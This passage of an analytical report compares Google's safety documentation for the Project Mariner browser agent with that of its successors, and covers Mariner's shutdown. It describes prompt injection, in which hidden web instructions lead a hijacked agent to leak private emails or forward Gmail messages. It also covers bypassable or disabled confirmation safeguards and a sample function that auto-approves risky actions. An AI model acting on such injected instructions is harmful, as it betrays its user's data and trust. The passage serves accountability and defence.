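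That section is missing from Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 20 May 2025, the day subscribers got Mariner. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists later versions dated 25 September, 7 October and 17 October. Google most likely added the ban on bypassing confirmations on 7 October, since that was launch day and the card it published then mentioned the ban. It may have added the sentence about sole responsibility in the same version or a later one.

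Google moved other responsibilities to developers in the same period. Under the May 2025 terms, developers could lower safety settings only "if necessary and appropriate". By March 2026 they were responsible for working out which settings were necessary and appropriate.

### How old the documentation is

The earliest dated copy of the Gemini API page is from May 2026, about seven months after launch, but most of its safety text probably dates from launch. An early edition of Google's parallel guide for Vertex AI, written when the October 2025 model was the only one available, already contained the three risks, the Pixel scam, and the sample instructions. The warning about the preview most likely dates from launch too, but no copy from October confirms this.

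Later changes are easier to follow because outsiders tracked them. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of edits to Google's documentation, shows that Google removed references to the October 2025 model from the safety sections on 25 June 2026, the day after it built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash. Tech Dev Notes' (2026) copy of the page shows that the preview warning was still there on 26 June.

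The later version that covers Gemini 4 omits the warning, the Pixel example and the reminder that the terms forbid bypassing confirmations. Google still tells developers to ask the user to confirm, but its sample function for doing so now prints the request and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The May version waited for a yes or a no. Google surely meant the new function as a placeholder, but programmers copy samples, and an application that used this one unchanged would approve every risky action automatically.

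### What a developer and a subscriber could learn

The fairest comparison of the two uses versions from spring 2026, because copies of the help page, the terms and the documentation are all available from between March and May.

| Question | Developer | Mariner subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks did Google name? | Misuse, mistakes, and prompt injection and scams, with examples | Mistakes and misuse; the help page doesn't mention prompt injection or scams |
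| Which safeguards did it describe? | Training, the per-step safety service, confirmations and system instructions, with several kinds of action that need approval | Confirmations with two example triggers, refusal of prohibited tasks, and take-over mode |
| Which limits did it admit? | Errors and security vulnerabilities, and some chance of falling for a scam | The safeguards may not always work |
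| What did it measure? | Success on web and mobile tasks; no safety figures for this model | Nothing on the help page; 83.5% on web tasks in the December 2024 announcement |
| Who outside Google tested it? | Browserbase, for task success only | Nobody on record |
| What must the reader do? | Isolate the agent, get the user's approval, supervise, and avoid sensitive data and irreversible actions | Watch important tasks and logged-in websites, and be ready to press "pause" |

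Google told developers more than it told subscribers on almost every question. The biggest difference was on prompt injection, a risk that subscribers also faced but that Google left out of their help page. The two groups were closest on measurement, because Google gave neither a safety figure for the product they were using.

Developers who paid for the API also had better data terms than Mariner's subscribers. Google promises not to use paying developers' prompts or responses to improve its products, but it trained on subscribers' conversations by default, even though they paid too. Developers on the free tier get terms closer to the subscribers', with possible human review and an instruction not to submit personal information.

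### Do the two readers need different information?

The different needs of subscribers and developers partly justify giving them different documentation. A subscriber can't put the agent in a different virtual machine, keep logs of its clicks or write its system instructions, so most of the developer documentation would be useless to them. A short help page is the right format for someone who wants to order groceries. Google also expected developers to test their own systems before launch, which requires technical detail.

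Some of this information would have helped subscribers as well as developers. A subscriber needs no technical knowledge to use the description of the Pixel scam, the list of actions that need approval or the advice on which tasks to avoid. Google had already written all three in plain English, and together they would take up less space than the help page's instructions on sharing a task.

Google could fairly argue that its advice to developers was too strict for Mariner's handling of passwords and card numbers, which users typed themselves. Developers got a bare model, while subscribers had Google's virtual machines, take-over mode and whatever website restrictions Google had added. A warning about sensitive data might have scared people away from a product that handled it reasonably well. But this argument doesn't apply to the inbox example, where the agent had to read private email to do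 the job. If something in Mariner made that safe when Google advised developers against it, Google should have told subscribers what it was.

Google could also point out that the card and documentation were public. But a subscriber would first have had to know that Mariner ran on versions of this model, which Google mentioned in one sentence of a post for developers. The word "Mariner" does not appear in the card. The March 2026 terms restrict the API to professional or business purposes, "not for consumer use", so Google clearly didn't expect consumers to read its developer pages.

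People who use agents that other companies build on the model may be worse off than Mariner's subscribers. Google's additional terms require those companies to pass on its requests for confirmation but not its warnings. The office-supplies agent would ask a customer to approve the order, but the customer might never learn that Google had advised the developer to keep the agent away from sensitive data. Google could have fixed this by requiring developers to show their users the preview warning.

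## May 2026 onward: the shutdown and the successors' documents

Google closed Project Mariner on 4 May 2026. In a short notice on Mariner's landing page, it thanked users, gave the date, said that Mariner's "technology voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for "complex tasks". APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), which draws on PCMag's report, describes the closure as coming without warning. Most people seem to have heard about it on 6 May, when Wired's Maxwell Zeff posted about the notice.

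Wired had already reported in March that Google was moving staff off the project. The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI* reported that some went to higher-priority work, while Thubron wrote that the staff were moving to a new web-browsing agent meant to compete with rivals' tools. These accounts could both be true. Google confirmed the changes and said the expertise would feed into other products. According to a Google spokesperson cited by The Indian Express (2026), some of Mariner's abilities were already in Gemini Agent, and its computer-use work would become part of the company's wider agent strategy.

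### No reason and no closing account

Google gave no reason in the notice, so the explanations in the press are mostly the journalists' own. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* pointed to the computing power an agent needs to read constant screenshots. It also pointed to the popularity of newer tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through a computer's command line.

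None of these outlets reported that safety was a reason for the shutdown, and there is no evidence that it was, though it may have played an indirect part. Thubron suggested that people wanted something faster, safer and more flexible than a bot "cautiously clicking around websites". Some of that caution came from the safeguards, since users were already complaining in June 2025 about how much oversight the agent needed.

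Searches found no final account from Google of incidents, misuse or safety findings, and no public report of a Mariner incident. The absence of public reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because few outsiders had access.

Subscribers had used the agent for 349 days, and Google kept histories of their tasks. Google could have reported how often the agent paused for approval, how often users pressed "cancel", how many requests the agent refused and how many pages contained hidden instructions. Companies rarely publish such figures for a discontinued experiment, and Google might have worried that they would help people attack the products that inherited the technology. But research prototypes are meant for learning, and Google could have shared the number of unwanted purchases without helping attackers.

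In the wording the press quoted, Google also didn't say what would happen to users' data. Subscribers had saved tasks and had shared recordings through links that anyone could open, so they had reason to ask whether those links still worked.

It is unclear how many of Mariner's documents are still online. Google replaced the landing page, and the newest copies of the product page and help page predate the shutdown. On 7 September 2026, Google's developer documentation still listed the October 2025 computer-use model as a "Legacy Preview", so developers could build on a version of Mariner's model four months after subscribers had lost access to Mariner.

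### Two help pages, two days apart

Gemini Agent is an experimental feature of the Gemini app that handles tasks in several steps, some of them in a live web browser. Most of Mariner's subscribers could switch to it immediately, because it was also available to US adults with a personal Google AI Ultra plan. The notice also directed companies with the business version of Ultra to Gemini Agent, even though Google excluded work accounts from it.

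Google had the Gemini Agent help page online by 11 March 2026, two days after the date of the stored copy of Mariner's page. The Gemini Agent page's safety text had not changed by 6 May, after Mariner's shutdown. Google therefore ran both agents for at least about two months and gave their users different information.

| Question | Project Mariner's help page | Gemini Agent's help page |
|---|---|---|
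| Which risks did Google name? | Mistakes and misuse | Mistakes, misuse, prompt injection, and the agent sharing private information with websites |
| Which safeguards did it describe? | Confirmations, refusal of prohibited tasks, take-over mode | The same three, and a preview of the agent's plan |
| Which actions trigger a confirmation? | Accepting terms and finalizing a transaction | Sending messages, changing data, buying things, submitting web forms and scheduling events |
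| Which limits did it admit? | The agent might not ask for confirmation or recognize a prohibited task | The safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks |
| What did it measure? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who outside Google tested it? | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| What must the user do? | Supervise risky tasks and be ready to stop the agent | The same, and keep passwords out of the chat, avoid scheduling sensitive tasks and delete saved browser data after sensitive sessions |

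The biggest difference is that Google explained how prompt injection works on the Gemini Agent page, which it had not done on Mariner's help page. The explanation is only a few sentences long and has its own heading under the possible risks of AI agents. It lists things a tricked agent might do, such as posting private information from the user's emails on a public website or forwarding Gmail messages to an outside service.

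Google called the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk". Supervision is difficult when the instructions may be invisible, because the user can only notice the agent behaving oddly, and forwarding an email takes seconds. Google asked users to take extra care when the agent handles important tasks, is signed in to sensitive sites, uses connected apps such as Gmail, or does anything where a mistake could matter. As with Mariner, it didn't mention the case where the agent simply reads text written by strangers.

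Google did answer two questions that it had left open for Mariner's users. It told Gemini Agent's users to take control of the browser and enter sensitive details on the web page instead of typing them into the chat. It also explained that the browser saves cookies for later sessions, including those that keep the user signed in. If a malicious page hijacks the agent, the agent might therefore be able to reach an account that the user signed in to days earlier. Google deserves credit for disclosing this, although clearing the sign-ins after each task would be a safer default.

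Google's advice still conflicts with the uses it advertises. It warned users not to schedule sensitive tasks, because they might be offline and unable to stop the agent. But one example on the same page was a daily 7 a.m. task in which the agent reads unread emails, creates to-do items and archives whatever is unimportant. Handling an inbox is surely a sensitive task. Google also offered a "Confirm all" button for approving a whole plan at once, which saves time but makes it easier to approve a bad step among several good ones.

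Mariner's page was better in one respect, because Google admitted there that the agent might fail to ask for confirmation. The phrase "don't guarantee protection" is vaguer, and a reader could take it to mean that the safeguards always work but don't cover everything.

Mariner's subscribers could choose which types of data Google trained on, but Gemini Agent required users to leave the Keep Activity setting on. On the help page, Google didn't mention any separate choice about training.

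### Computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash

On 24 June 2026 Google built computer use into one of its main models, so developers no longer needed the separate model from October 2025. In *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Quiros (2026) said Google had used "targeted adversarial training" to reduce "some of the prompt injection risks". He also announced two optional safeguards for enterprises. One requires the user's explicit confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when Google's system identifies an indirect prompt injection.

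The training seems a sensible response to Google DeepMind's 2025 tests, in which training with an email tool did little to stop the strongest attack through a calendar. Training on the clicks and screenshots of computer use should help more, but Google gave no attack success rate to show how much. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google hadn't backed the claim with published research or red-team results. The September documentation has no figures either, and searches up to early October 2026 found none elsewhere. Google had published such rates for Gemini 2.5 in May 2025, so it disclosed less about this risk for the newer model.

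Figures on ability were easier to find. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4 on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer tasks, compared with 65.1 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The Next Web correctly described the injection detector, which scans screenshots for hidden instructions, as opt-in. Its claim that confirmations are also opt-in looks doubtful, at least for the Gemini API. According to the September documentation, Google's safety service checks by default whether an action needs approval, using seven categories that include payments, messages, new accounts and legal terms. Developers can switch some categories off, though the service may still request confirmation. The enterprise version may work differently.

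Google didn't explain why the detector is off by default. It may slow the agent down or stop it on harmless pages. In January 2025, OpenAI had published a detection rate and a count of false alarms for its Operator monitor, which developers could use to decide whether the monitor was worth the interruptions. Google published neither, so developers have to measure these themselves. Some code samples in Google's documentation, including the one for a complete agent loop, switch the detector on, so programmers who copy them will get it.

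Developers can switch off confirmations. Google's example is an agent that archives old log files, where constant requests would be pointless. However, people who use the finished product may not know which confirmations the developer removed.

On 7 September, Google was still advising developers in its preview warning to keep computer use away from sensitive data.

Google also moved faster with a newer agent. *Gemini 3.5* announced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs around the clock and takes actions for its user. Trusted testers got it that day in May 2026, and Google planned to offer a beta version to US Ultra subscribers the following week. Testers had Mariner for five months before subscribers got it. Google may have needed less time because it had already run two similar agents, but a week leaves little time for testers to find problems or for Google to tell subscribers about them.

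### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Mariner had an entry in the 2024 edition of the Index, when Google had only announced it. It almost certainly has none in the 2025 edition, although that edition covers agents up to 31 December 2025, and customers had been paying for access for seven months by then. Staufer and colleagues list "Google Project Mariner" among the roughly 95 products they considered, but the Google agents they discuss among the final 30 are Gemini, Gemini CLI (a command-line tool) and Gemini Enterprise. They excluded limited pre-releases, and may have counted Mariner as one because it was a prototype for US subscribers to one expensive plan.

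The AI Agent Index's closest entry to one for a successor is its Gemini entry. The entry's description of guardrails comes from the October 2025 computer-use model and lists training to recognize high-stakes actions and safety monitoring while the model runs. Its list of risks that Google evaluated comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested for breaches of usage policy, help with weapons and cyberattacks, autonomy and deception. The entry lists "None found" under sandboxing, meaning the isolation of the agent from other systems.

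The entry therefore draws on information about a developer product and a general model to describe an app that millions of consumers use. The researchers' rule was to record features of the agent, not the underlying model, so they presumably borrowed this material because Google had published little about the app. The entry also doesn't list prompt injection as a risk, although Google had published injection results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. A reader who relied on the entry would underestimate what Google had tested on the model and might assume it had tested more on the app than it had.

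### What Google may have learned from Mariner

Google hasn't credited Mariner with any particular safety improvement, so the connections have to come from comparing the documents.

The safeguards on the Gemini Agent page are the part most likely to come from Mariner. Confirmations, refusal of prohibited tasks and take-over mode all reappear there, in places almost word for word. Mariner reached subscribers first, so Google probably adapted Mariner's text, but Mariner's page is undated and its text could instead have been adapted from Gemini Agent's. The advice to type passwords into the website and not the chat may also come from Mariner, whose agent sometimes paused to ask users for information, but the case is weaker because this is standard advice for any chatbot.

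The confirmation categories in Gemini 3.5 Flash probably come from the sample rules that Google gave developers in October 2025, which covered most of the same actions. Versions of that model powered Mariner, so the experience of Mariner's users may have shaped the rules, though developers who built on the model could equally have shaped them.

A simpler explanation for the warnings about connected apps and scheduled tasks is that Gemini Agent has features Mariner's help page didn't describe. Those features create new risks, so the longer list of warnings doesn't mean that Google had become more open.

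The section on prompt injection is the most valuable addition, and Mariner is probably not the main reason for it. Google had already been working on the problem across its products. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* described layers of protection for the Gemini app in June 2025, and Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) called indirect prompt injection the "primary new threat" to every browser agent. Researchers had also found prompt injection weaknesses in rival browsers, including Perplexity's Comet. If the experience of Mariner's subscribers had prompted the warning, Google would presumably have added it to Mariner's help page too, but it still wasn't there in March 2026.
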